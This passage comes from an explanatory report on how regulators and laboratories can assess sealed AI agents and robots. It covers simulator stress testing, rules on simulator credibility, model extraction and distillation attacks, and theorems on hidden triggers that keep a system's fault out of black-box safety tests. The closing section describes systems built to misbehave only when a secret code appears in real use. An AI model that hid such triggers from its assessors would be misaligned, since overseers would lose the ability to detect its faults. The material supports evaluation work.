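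The 18 per cent is the share of starting situations in which the program could find a near-collision, not the risk of one. The researchers had deliberately chosen situations likely to lead to trouble. For the other 82 situations, they could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the program had failed to find one. The 3/n rule doesn't help, because the runs were neither independent nor typical of normal flying.

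The most useful discovery was a fault in encounters between three aircraft. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then instructed all of them to keep the same rate of climb, so they flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence for the method because it confirms that the search found a real design fault in a program whose code the researchers could not read.

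Other failures were harder to learn from. In some, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. The designers could have made the system warn pilots earlier, but then it would also have given more unnecessary warnings.

A variant of the method runs two systems in parallel simulators with the same seeds and looks for cases in which only one fails. Starting from 2,700 encounters, the researchers collected 27,000 runs in each direction. They found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. A regulator could use the same variant after a software update to look for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't. Differential assessment, by contrast, looks for changes in a description of the agent, without accounting for how likely a failure is.

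The researchers' results show that a sealed program is enough for this kind of search. But they were part of the FAA's validation team, not third-party assessors, so their work is not evidence that a developer would give such a program to an outside assessor.

### When simulated results carry over

The simulated aircraft differed from real ones in ways that could affect the results in either direction. Their sensors had no noise, and their pilots always obeyed, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one. Real pilots who respond late, or not at all, could cause near-collisions that the simulator would never produce. The simulator also left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. Lee and colleagues point out that some of the sudden manoeuvres they found are therefore even rarer in reality than their model predicts.

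The choice of situations matters as much as the physics. Lee and colleagues reproduce results from an FAA report that compared the two systems on three sets of simulated encounters:

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near-collisions with TCAS | Near-collisions with ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 0.022% | 0.017% | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |

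The rate for TCAS is almost 190 times higher in the last set than in the first, although the system is the same, so a single figure for its risk would mostly reflect the set of encounters used. But ACAS X did better than TCAS in all three sets, which suggests that a simulator can be reasonably reliable for comparing the safety of two products even when it gives a poor estimate of how safe either one is. This would help a county choosing between robots more than a county that had set a maximum failure rate.

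All three sets are simulated, however, so agreement between them is not evidence about real flights. Verma and colleagues' café robot also existed only in a simulator, OpenRAVE, so the near-zero error of the learned description measures only how well the description predicted simulated results.

The direct way to check a simulator is to run the same cases in both places and count the disagreements. It is less powerful than it sounds. A robot that fails on the street must either fail in the simulator too or belong to the cases where the simulator wrongly shows a success, so

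real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of wrongly simulated successes

Suppose the robot completes a million simulated crossings without a failure, so the first term is below 3 in a million. The county also repeats 300 of the crossings on a closed street, and the robot succeeds every time, as the simulator predicted. By the 3/n rule, the second term could still be as high as 1 in 100. The county can conclude only that the real failure rate is below about 1 per cent, which the 300 real crossings would have shown without any simulation. To support a claim about road deaths this way, a company would have to check the simulator over 275 million real miles, the driving it was using the simulator to avoid.

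A simulator can support stronger claims if the assessor knows how its results differ from reality. Suppose engineers compare real and simulated braking, and the stopping distances never differ by more than 8 centimetres. If the robot stops at least 50 centimetres short of the kerb in every simulated run, an error of that size won't matter. The assessor should therefore record the margin in each run, as well as whether the robot passed.

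This works well for brakes because small errors in the simulator usually lead to small errors in the result. It works less well for a neural network that interprets camera images. A margin in centimetres doesn't help if the network recognises every simulated ambulance but misses a real one because of a reflection that the simulator doesn't draw.

In practice, simulated failures are easier to trust than simulated successes, because an assessor can check them one at a time. If the search program reports that the robot blocks an ambulance hidden by a van, the county can park a van on a closed street and test whether the robot does the same there. If it doesn't, the county has lost only an afternoon. The successes are too numerous to check this way.

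It also helps to replace parts of the simulation with real components. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, define several stages. *Software-in-the-loop* testing runs the vehicle's program on an ordinary computer. *Hardware-in-the-loop* testing uses the final hardware of part of the vehicle and feeds it artificial signals. *Vehicle-in-the-loop* testing combines a real vehicle with a virtual environment. At this stage, a real robot could drive along a closed pavement and respond to an ambulance that existed only in its sensor signals. This would test the robot's physical braking without anyone having to stage an emergency.

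### How the EU rules assess a simulator

European regulators have already had to decide when to accept simulated evidence. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer may use virtual tests to support its application for approval, but it also has to show that the simulation is credible. Part 4 of Annex III, in the text published on EUR-Lex, lists five properties to assess:

- capability, or what the simulation can do and what risks come with it
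- accuracy, or how well it reproduces the target data
- correctness, or how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability, or what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose, or how well it suits this vehicle and the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

The manufacturer has to provide a good deal of evidence for these:

| Subject | What the manufacturer has to provide |
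|---|---|
| Versions | A record of changes and reviews, and a stored copy of every version that produced data for certification |
| Staff | Reasons for confidence in the people who validate the simulation and those who use it |
| Input data | The data used to validate the models, evidence that they cover the intended functions, and the methods used to adjust the models to them |
| Output data | A link from every result to the set-up that produced it, and a way to repeat random runs exactly |
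| Assumptions | The reasons for them, the limits they impose, the level of fidelity needed and the sources of uncertainty |
| Code | Tests showing that no numerical or logical flaws affect the models |

The rules distinguish *verification*, which establishes whether the simulator meets its own specification, from *validation*, which establishes how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. For example, a simulator that meets its specification would still fail validation if the specification gave the wrong friction value for wet asphalt.

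The manufacturer has to justify that the tolerance for the gap between simulated and real results "is acceptable for the test objective". That clause doesn't set a number, which is sensible because a few centimetres matter more when a car is parking than when it is following another on a motorway. But it means the manufacturer proposes the standard by which the authority will judge its simulator, and an authority without simulation experts of its own would find it hard to challenge that standard.

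The amount of scrutiny depends on the consequences for human safety and on how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools need the full assessment, some need none, and for those in between the assessor decides. The outcome defines the "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence, rather than a simple pass or fail. For example, a simulator might be acceptable for motorway driving in dry weather but not for snow.

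The authority mainly examines the manufacturer's documents. Under one clause, the authority "may not substitute its judgment" on staff competence "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this forbids the authority to defer to the manufacturer. But the preceding clause bases the decision on the manufacturer's own quality system, so the drafters may have meant that the authority must not overrule the manufacturer.

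The EU also requires tests with real vehicles. In one, a pedestrian standing in the lane becomes visible only when the car in front swerves away. In another, a pedestrian walks out at 5 kilometres per hour from behind an obstruction in a car park. The authority can compare the results with those from the simulator, but only for situations tested on the track.

This system relies on the developer's own simulator, so the developer can keep its driving software closed but has to document the simulator. The test data, assumptions and calibration methods are outside-the-box information, and some of them may be valuable secrets. Srivastava proposes a minimal interface with nothing behind it open to inspection, which would satisfy these rules only if someone else supplied the simulator and vouched for it.

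### What changed in 2026

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation to let manufacturers sell unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking. The earlier scheme allowed only 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The amendment adds test scenarios for parking and lets the approval authority set the criteria for passing and ask for extra scenarios. It doesn't change the rules on the credibility of simulators.

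The larger change came in June 2026, when the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that their vehicles drive at least as well as a competent human. Their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also monitor how the vehicles perform after sale and equip them to record safety data.

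There are two texts, a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation for the approval of vehicles. The second, draft Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected the rules to take effect in roughly a month, but the UN (2026) notified governments of the draft only on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

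A paragraph added late to the global technical regulation requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that follows vehicle regulation. GlobalAutoRegs lists the document containing this paragraph as part of the text submitted for the June vote.

The assessor's role was still under discussion in the spring. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the engineering association SAE proposed guidance under which an assessor could decide that more scenarios were necessary and ask the manufacturer for the evidence. The assessor would then run *confirmatory tests* to check that the manufacturer's results were accurate. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the European Commission proposed allowing these tests to be virtual, within the limits of the simulation tools. Tests run in the manufacturer's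 simulator would expose false reporting but repeat any error in the simulator, so a test on a track or in a different simulator would be better evidence. The drafters presented revised guidance in September, and GlobalAutoRegs records no final adoption at that session.

Regulators are also considering virtual tests as an optional replacement for physical ones in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists several issues that a workshop on the subject left open, including the qualifications that authorities and testing services need, the levels of credibility, and the treatment of uncertainty and safety margins. An assessor would need answers on these issues before accepting a simulated pass without a physical test.

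These rules cover motor vehicles, not delivery robots or software agents. A county that wanted to borrow the approach could start with the requirement to state a simulator's scope and limitations, because it takes little effort to meet and applies to any product.

### When the simulator is wrong

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's mistakes carry over into the description of the agent. They suggest in the ethics statement of their 2021 paper that research on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, could deal with this problem separately.

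Formal verification can prove that a simulator correctly computes what its designers specified, but not that the specification is right. If the designers assumed that all kerbs are 10 centimetres high, the simulator could pass verification even though real kerbs vary in height.

The problem is especially serious for the 2021 algorithm because one run can determine an entry in the description. If the robot climbs the simulated kerb, the finished model will list climbing kerbs as an ability of the robot, without qualification. Nothing in the entry shows that the result depends on the height of the simulated kerb. Running more queries reduces errors due to chance but doesn't correct errors in the simulator, which will produce the same wrong answer each time.

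One check is to vary the uncertain settings, such as kerb height and pavement friction, and see which entries change. An entry that holds for every plausible setting deserves more trust. The search program from adaptive stress testing could do this too, if the assessor included those settings among the disturbances and gave each a probability.

Running the same queries in a second simulator can also expose mistakes. If the results disagree, at least one simulator is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, since their developers may have taken the same wrong value from the same textbook.

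Physical tests are the best check, and the readable description has an advantage over a plain failure rate here because each entry makes definite predictions that can be tested. For the truck, the assessor can confirm that loading works when the truck and the package are in the same place, then try it with the truck moved away, and then with the package moved away. These three trials cover both preconditions in that entry. In general, an entry with k preconditions needs k + 1 trials, one with every condition met and one for each condition with only that condition missing. If the agent's results don't vary, an assessor could run these trials in an afternoon on a closed street. The trials can still miss a precondition that exists only in reality. For example, they will reveal that the road must be dry only if one of them happens to take place in the rain.

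Records from after the sale can fill some of that gap. The UN rules will require manufacturers to collect them for cars, and a county could ask the same of delivery robots. If a robot yields to ambulances according to the description, but an incident report shows one that didn't, either the simulator was wrong or the robot has changed. The assessor can recreate the incident in the simulator to find out which. If both the original version of the robot and the version now on the street yield in the recreation, the fault is probably in the simulator, and the assessor should recheck every other entry that depended on the same part of it.

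## Protecting trade secrets in sealed models and in answers to queries

To recreate an incident in its own simulator, an assessor needs a working copy of the robot's software, which the maker may refuse to send. Manufacturers face the same problem with their suppliers. A carmaker that buys brakes from one supplier and an engine controller from another wants to simulate the whole car before building it, but each supplier wants to keep its design secret. The usual compromise is a *sealed model*, which the carmaker can run but not read.

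### Compiled components in another firm's simulator

Many suppliers use the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a free standard that more than 230 software tools support. Under the Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification*, the supplier packs its component into a ZIP file that contains a readable list of the component's inputs, outputs and settings, along with the program as either source code or compiled code. A supplier with secrets to protect includes only the compiled code, because it consists of machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can hardly read.

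The carmaker's simulator controls the component with a fixed set of commands. It passes in the current inputs, advances the component by a small time step, reads the outputs and repeats. For a pavement robot, the inputs could be a camera image and the wheel speeds, and the outputs new commands for the wheels.

The same compiled file works in any simulator that supports the standard and runs on the right type of computer. If regulators adopted the standard, robot makers would not need to write a separate connection for each independent simulator. Version 3.0 made it easier to package control software and added a data type for complex sensor signals. The standard also has optional functions that save and restore a component's complete internal state. A robot that supported them could start every query with the same memory, which Bramblett and colleagues' interface does not guarantee.

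A large language model is too big to ship this way. Its developer could supply a small component that forwards each situation to the developer's servers, but the assessor would then be testing whatever runs on those servers.

Wolf, Schleipen and Frey, in *Secure Exchange of Black-Box Simulation Models using Functional Mockup Interface* (2023), consider what each side risks when exchanging simulation models. The supplier's model may contain the product's actual control software, which improves accuracy, but somebody could in theory work out the design from the compiled code. Suppliers can scramble the code to make this harder, or encrypt it until it runs.

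The recipient of a sealed model can't check what is in the file, which may contain malicious code or collect information about the rest of the simulation. For a regulator, that includes the secret test scenarios, so the regulator should run sealed components on a computer with no internet connection. This rules out components that forward data to the developer.

Wolf and colleagues propose that suppliers digitally sign the file, so that the recipient can confirm that nobody has altered it since. A regulator could later use the signature to show exactly which file it tested, but the signature would not show that the model is accurate.

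### What a grid operator requires

Electricity grids offer a closer precedent, because a body with public duties uses companies' simulation models to decide what may connect. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the power system in eastern and south-eastern Australia. Under AEMO's *Modelling requirements*, a company that wants to connect a wind farm must submit a simulation model of it at least three months before commissioning, and a version validated against measurements within three months of the final commissioning tests. AEMO runs these models in a simulation of the grid to see how the new equipment would respond to faults.

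The operator uses two kinds of model. A *root mean square* (RMS) model treats voltages and currents as smooth waves, which is accurate enough for most conditions. An *electromagnetic transient* (EMT) model calculates them in much finer time steps and can represent fast control and protection systems.

The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the rules, explains in *National Electricity Amendment (Generating System Model Guidelines) Rule 2017* (2017) that AEMO typically needs source code for RMS models but not for the more detailed EMT models. Some companies had told the commission that EMT models could be more commercially sensitive because they show in more detail how the equipment works. The commission's consultants advised that sealing and encryption could protect EMT models adequately.

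AEMO wants source code mainly to recompile the models whenever the simulation software changes version, rather than to inspect them (*Management of NEM connected plant models*, 2024). The newest version makes recompiling unnecessary, as AEMO notes in a factsheet on the change, but AEMO still requires the code.

The other uses are rarer. Engineers sometimes have to read the code to find out why a simulation crashes, or to investigate incidents and rule breaches that they can't otherwise explain. AEMO also requires diagrams of the control logic, because source code can be very hard to interpret without them. The Australian practice therefore supports sealed models for routine testing but not for accident investigations. It also gives the operator more information than Srivastava's minimal interface would, even when the model is sealed.

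The AEMC's *Confidentiality Arrangements in Respect of Information Required for Power System Studies* (2009) allows the operator to pass source code to other companies only in forms such as compiled or encrypted files. A network company can therefore simulate a neighbouring wind farm without learning how its turbines work.

### The South Australian blackout

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three high-voltage lines in South Australia and caused six voltage dips within two minutes. Nine wind farms then cut their output by 456 megawatts, a quarter of the state's demand, in less than seven seconds. The link to neighbouring Victoria carried so much extra power that a protection system disconnected it, and about 850,000 customers lost their supply.

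Engineers design wind turbines to stay connected during a brief voltage dip, which they call "riding through" it. AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) attributes most of the lost output to a setting that limited how many dips a turbine would ride through in two minutes. The effect of the setting is easy to see by comparing wind farms:

| Wind farm | Dips its turbines would ride through | Dips that triggered ride-through | Result |
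|---|---|---|---|
| Clements Gap | 2 | 3 | Disconnected |
| North Brown Hill | 2 | 3 | Most turbines disconnected |
| Hornsdale | 5 | 6 | Stopped generating |
| Snowtown North | 5 | 6 | Stopped generating |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | Kept running |

AEMO had not known about this limit. None of the affected wind farms' simulation models included it, and nobody had reported a case of turbines shutting down after repeated dips. AEMO's later simulations indicate that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept generating.

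Opening the models would probably not have helped. The rules already required power producers to submit model source code, and reading it could not have revealed a feature of the turbines that the models left out. If AEMO had simulated three dips in two minutes, the model of Clements Gap would have kept running.

A physical test could have revealed the limit, but only if it had repeated the voltage dip. AEMO rarely tests ride-through by causing a fault on the real network, because this endangers the network and the equipment. European manufacturers test single turbines with portable equipment, but AEMO knew of nobody who had used it to test several faults in quick succession. AEMO's own simulations concentrated on severe faults, such as those with the lowest voltage and the longest duration, so even an accurate model might have passed.

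The turbine's response depended on how many dips it had already counted, but the 2021 interrogation algorithm assumes that agents have no such memory. An assessor of delivery robots should likewise test whether a robot that yields to one ambulance also yields to the third one in two minutes.

Pacific Hydro, which ran Clements Gap, had not known about the limit either, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Energy Regulator v Pacific Hydro Clements Gap Pty Ltd* (2021). Suzlon, which designed and installed the turbines, had applied the setting. The court still ordered Pacific Hydro to pay A$1.1 million because it had run the turbines for more than three years with settings that neither the network company nor AEMO had approved. The regulator dropped its claim that the turbines had contributed to the blackout, so the court did not rule on it.

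The penalties for four wind farm operators came to A$6.15 million, according to the Australian Energy Regulator. Such penalties give operators a strong reason to ask their suppliers what is in the equipment. A county could similarly make a delivery company responsible for the settings of its robots, whoever made them.

Within a week of the blackout, Suzlon raised the limit at Clements Gap to between 15 and 20 dips. Changing the settings can alter a product's behaviour considerably without new software. A regulator that accepts a sealed model should therefore require the maker to declare the settings as well as the software version, and should compare the model with the product after every serious incident. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs may offer a stronger link between the model and the product.

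### How much the answers can reveal

Sealing a model protects its contents from anyone who opens the file, but an outsider may still learn a lot from its answers. Model extraction takes two main forms. The outsider may calculate the model's internal numbers, which is feasible when the model has a simple, known form and gives precise answers. They may instead train their own model on the answers, so that it behaves similarly but has different internal numbers. Engineers call this second method *distillation*, and many companies use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

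*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the simple models companies then offered online could be copied quickly and cheaply. On Amazon's service, it took 650 queries to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits and 1,485 to copy one that predicted people's incomes. The 1,485 queries took about two and a half minutes and cost about 15 cents. Two decision trees on another service, BigML, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries to copy. All four copies gave the same answers as the originals. Amazon's service made copying easier by returning exact probabilities as well as the predicted category.

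Language models are far larger, and in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only a small part of the models they attacked. For less than $20, they obtained the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. This layer turns the model's internal values into a score for each possible next piece of text. The work took up to tens of millions of very short queries. They also found the unpublished width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal layers and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted the functions that had made the attack possible.

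The copying campaigns that AI companies have reported since then targeted models' abilities instead of their weights. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to reveal its reasoning.

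Anthropic gave the most detailed figures the same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. These figures don't measure how much the resulting models improved.

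The interrogation experiments used far fewer queries than most of these efforts:

| Effort | What it produced | Queries or exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogation of ten planning domains | Complete capability models | 17 to 535 on average |
| Interrogation of one map of a cooking game | One capability model | 11,115 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, online services | Exact working copies of small models | 650 to 4,013 |
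| Carlini and colleagues, Ada and Babbage | One layer of each model | Up to tens of millions |
| Campaigns reported by Anthropic | Training material for other models | Over 150,000 to over 13 million per company |

The figures suggest that querying a large model is a poor way to copy it, but they don't show that a few hundred queries are harmless for a modern agent, because a query can be anything from a single word to an hour of driving. The people who asked the queries also had different aims. Verma and colleagues chose queries that would reveal preconditions and effects, whereas a thief with the same number of queries would choose different ones.

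The amount of information in the answers is a better guide to how much they can reveal. Suppose the vocabulary describes each situation in 20 true-or-false statements and no plan has more than three steps. Each answer then contains at most 22 bits, 20 for the final state and two for the step count, so 500 answers contain at most 11,000 bits, or about 1.4 kilobytes. Even a small neural network with a million 16-bit weights takes up two megabytes, so nobody could work out arbitrary weights from those answers alone.

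But whoever runs the simulator sees much more than the answers. If each of the 500 queries takes a minute and the robot issues 20 commands a second, the simulator's log will contain 600,000 situations, each paired with the robot's command. Engineers can use such a log to train another robot to imitate the first. The leak comes mainly from the log, which the assessor may not need after extracting the answers.

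A small leak can also matter. If the maker's secret is the exact distance at which its robot starts to slow down for a pedestrian, a dozen well-chosen runs may be enough to find it.

### Whether the finished description is itself a secret

Much of a capability model would not be secret. Any customer can see that a robot has to be next to a parcel to pick it up. The café robot's entry for picking up items would not help a rival build a better gripper.

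The failure rates are more sensitive. A competitor could quote them in its advertising, or concentrate on the situations where the robot does badly. The description could also show habits that the maker hadn't noticed, like the planner's preference for block C in Bramblett and colleagues' tests. If the product isn't on sale yet, even a plain list of capabilities may reveal the maker's plans.

Some entries could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to competition. A thief could use a description that specifies exactly what makes a delivery robot stop and unlock its lid. The maker may call this a trade secret, but the regulator should treat it as a security risk and decide separately who needs to know.

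The assessor partly controls how much of the design leaks by choosing the vocabulary. A county that cares about ambulances needs statements about ambulances, kerbs and whether the robot has yielded, but not a separate statement for every centimetre of braking distance. A coarser vocabulary reveals less, but it also makes the description less accurate if a detail the assessor left out turns out to affect safety.

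Tschider (2021), in *Beyond the "Black Box"*, would divide public from secret information differently. She argues that how a company trains and maintains an AI system determines how safe it is, and that the algorithm may be impossible to explain anyway. Companies could therefore keep the algorithm secret, but they would disclose details of the training, the development process and the wider system, and submit to black-box testing. On this view, a capability model is useful but leaves out the information that explains the results. Many developers would probably find it easier to publish a capability model than their training methods.

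### Safeguards and what they cost the assessor

The developer can keep the agent on its own servers and let the assessor send queries over the internet. The assessor never receives the code or weights, and the developer can update the safeguards if it notices copying. But the developer also sees every query. It could train the next version on the test scenarios, or answer from a special version that nobody else uses. To guard against this, the assessor can keep some scenarios back for a later round of testing, and can buy an ordinary copy of the product to repeat a sample of the tests.

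Query limits make copying harder, but they also weaken the assessor's conclusions. An assessor who is limited to 500 runs and sees no failures can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent. Lee and colleagues used 200,000 simulated runs to look for near-collisions between two aircraft. A limit low enough to stop Tramèr and colleagues from copying models in 2016 would have made such a search impossible.

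A thief can also get round limits per account by using many accounts, as the 24,000 in Anthropic's report show, while an honest assessor with one account would be fully restricted. It would be better to give a vetted assessor a high limit and restrict what leaves the test site. NTIA also recommends vetting researchers before giving them access to certain parts of a system, and monitoring how they use that access.

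Giving less detailed answers protects trade secrets more than setting a low limit on queries does. The software could return only the step count and the final state, and delete the log of individual commands. But then the assessor could not consult the log after an accident or measure near misses, which adaptive stress testing needs to find rare failures. One solution is to encrypt the full log and let the assessor open it only for an investigation.

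Confidentiality agreements rely on people instead of technology, and enforcing them can take a lot of work. At AEMO, for example, companies send source code to a mailbox that only two employees can open. Anyone else who needs a piece of code has to justify the request and get a manager's approval. They may not put the code on a network drive or cloud service, and they must delete it afterwards and confirm the deletion by email. Outside consultants sign a confidentiality undertaking before they start. AEMO reviews staff access to its model stores every quarter and publishes a monthly list of the companies that have received models.

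A small county could not easily copy all this, but it could hire a laboratory that already does it. If the confidentiality agreement covers every test result, the laboratory might discover that a robot drives into ambulances and be unable to warn anyone except the maker. The county should insist on an exception for safety risks before testing starts, while it can still refuse the robot a permit. Compulsory deletion also makes the laboratory's work hard to check, so the laboratory should at least keep the queries, the answers and the signature of the tested file.

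The assessor can also limit what it publishes. It might give the regulator the full capability model and the public only a summary, such as the streets and weather conditions in which the robot is safe. This protects the maker fairly well, but it undermines the purpose of the Arizona State method, which was to help users understand what their machines can do. A customer could not learn from a summary about road safety whether the robot keeps groceries cold. Publishing the conditions and outcomes of every capability, but only rough success rates, would probably serve customers better.

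### When the law permits learning from tests

Trade secret law protects information against improper acquisition, but not against discovery by fair means. Under the United States' Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering and independent derivation are not "improper means". The Supreme Court took the same view of state trade secret law in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* in 1974. A laboratory that buys a delivery robot and works out its braking rule by stepping in front of it has not stolen a trade secret. A rival company may do the same, so a maker that sells its robots openly already runs some of the risk of disclosure that it fears from an assessor.

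A contract can remove the general freedom to reverse engineer products. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a US appeals court enforced a software licence that prohibited reverse engineering, although copyright law might otherwise have allowed it. If the county's laboratory accepts similar terms in exchange for a sealed model, it can't rely on that freedom.

The number of queries can also affect whether they are lawful. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used an automated program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court held that the database behind the quotes could be a trade secret even though anyone could request a single quote, and that collecting so much of it automatically could be improper. In 2024, the court upheld a finding of misappropriation. The case concerned a database, so it doesn't settle whether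 millions of queries to an AI model are lawful, but an assessor should not assume that a large automated test is permitted just because each query is.

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 is more explicit about testing. It permits anyone to acquire information by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is available to the public. The same applies to a product that the tester lawfully possesses, unless the tester has a valid legal duty not to acquire the secret, which a confidentiality agreement can create. It is less clear whether an agent that outsiders can reach only over the internet counts as a product "made available to the public", particularly if the developer admits only approved users.

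EU copyright law gives software users a further right that a contract can't remove. Under the Software Directive of 2009, someone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works to find out the ideas behind it, as long as they do so while using it as they are entitled to. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), where a company had studied a licensed program to write a competing one. The right belongs to people with a copy, so it would more clearly help a laboratory that had received a compiled component than one that could only send queries to the developer's server.

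A laboratory may be allowed to learn a trade secret but not to publish it. If it discovers the braking rule by testing a robot it bought without restrictions, trade secret law generally allows it to report the rule. If it was testing under a confidentiality agreement, publishing the rule could be a breach of contract and a misuse of the secret, unless an exception applies. A company can share a secret with people who agree to protect it and still keep its legal protection, as turbine makers do when they send source code to AEMO, so Tschider overstates the law when she writes that trade secret status "prohibits sharing the details". A confidential assessment is therefore much safer for a developer than open publication. However, what the county can tell residents about a robot may depend on the terms of access, whatever powers other laws give it to demand information.

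## What behaviour alone cannot show

A county's laboratory can misjudge a robot even if it has a sealed copy, a decent simulator and permission to report whatever it finds. The robot may still fail in a situation that nobody thought to test, and its software may react to the test itself. When the laboratory does find a failure, it may not be able to tell from its records why the robot failed.

### Conditions that the tests leave out

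Suppose a robot blocks ambulances only under a condition that arises in one test in a million. If a laboratory runs 10,000 random tests, its chance of meeting the condition even once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance it would need about three million tests, which is the 3/n rule again. If the condition is just as rare on the street and the county's robots make 10,000 crossings a day, one of them will meet it about every hundred days.

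The problem is worse when a condition is rare in tests but common in use. Vishal Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, worked out how wrong an assessor can then be. (He is at Johns Hopkins University and is not the Siddharth Srivastava of the interrogation papers.) He compares a safe system with an unsafe one and assumes that:

- the condition, or *trigger*, arises in tests with a probability of at most ε and in real use with a probability of at least δ
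- without the trigger, the two systems behave identically
- with the trigger, their outputs never overlap, so one encounter exposes the unsafe system
- the assessor sees only outputs and has no data from real use.

If the assessor draws m tests at random, then every method of estimating the risk in use has an average error, on at least one of the two systems, of

error ≥ (δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

where L is the difference the trigger makes to the average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1.

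For example, suppose the simulator takes its weather from a desert city, so heavy rain falls in one test in a million. The robot never yields in heavy rain, and in Miami it rains heavily during a tenth of crossings. This robot's failure rate in use is 10 per cent, and a sound robot's is zero. After 10,000 tests, the formula gives a minimum error of about 2.5 percentage points. Some error is unavoidable because both robots will very probably produce the same 10,000 failure-free runs, so the laboratory has to give them the same grade. Reporting zero would be wrong by 10 points for the bad robot, and reporting 5 per cent would be wrong by 5 points for both. The formula gives half of that 5 because its proof is looser than it needs to be.

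The laboratory has this problem because it accepts whatever weather the simulator supplies. An assessor who controls the simulator's state can set the weather to rain. If each run independently has a 50% chance of heavy rain, the chance of seeing none in ten runs is 1 in 1,024.

The assessor doesn't always have to guess which conditions trigger a fault, because many ordinary faults depend on only a few circumstances. Suppose the vocabulary has 20 statements, and the laboratory sets each one true or false by tossing a coin. A fault that requires three particular values, such as heavy rain, a parcel on board and a blocked kerb ramp, turns up in one run in eight on average, compared with about one in a million for a fault that requires particular values for all 20. A hundred runs have a better than 98 per cent chance of covering all 9,120 possible combinations of three values. This assumes that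 the simulator can produce every combination and that the vocabulary contains the statements that matter, since the coin tosses can't test the effect of rain if no statement mentions it.

Vishal Srivastava's second theorem covers assessors who choose their own tests. In his example, a random formula scatters the triggers over all possible inputs, so earlier answers give no clue to where the next trigger is. Every test then has the same chance ε of hitting one, and the minimum error is (εL/4)(1 − mε). For a one-in-a-million trigger, that is about a quarter of a millionth. Srivastava points out that the figure is tiny because triggers scattered this way are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. A fault this rare is still a serious concern in a system that could kill thousands of people in one failure, but in a delivery robot it would add little to the ordinary risks of the street.

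A trigger can be common in use and almost impossible to find in tests only if somebody keeps a secret. His third theorem uses a *trapdoor function*, a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse without a key. The system's operating environment has the key and puts a valid code into every input. The assessor could try codes for years without finding one. The proof also assumes that the assessor cannot run the calculation forwards, and under that assumption a long password would work just as well.

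Controlling the simulator does not help the assessor against a secret code. But the theorem also assumes that the assessor cannot observe the system in real use, where it misbehaves every time. Anyone who watched it there for an afternoon would see the fault.

The theorem on white-box access is likewise better evidence for monitoring products in use than for giving assessors access to internals. It concerns a *probe*, a program that reads the system's internal state to detect the trigger. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, both when the trigger is present and when it is absent, then under the theorem about 62,000 samples from real use, and as many from tests, are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The black-box assessor in the earlier theorems had no samples from real use. With such samples, a black-box assessor could estimate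 the risk by counting failures, provided the harm is visible in the outcome. By the same inequality that Vishal Srivastava uses, 738 samples would be enough for the same precision and confidence.

He also says his worst cases do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. For a county testing robots, the practical dangers are that the vocabulary lacks a word or that the simulator lacks a feature, as when the wind farm models left out the limit on voltage dips.

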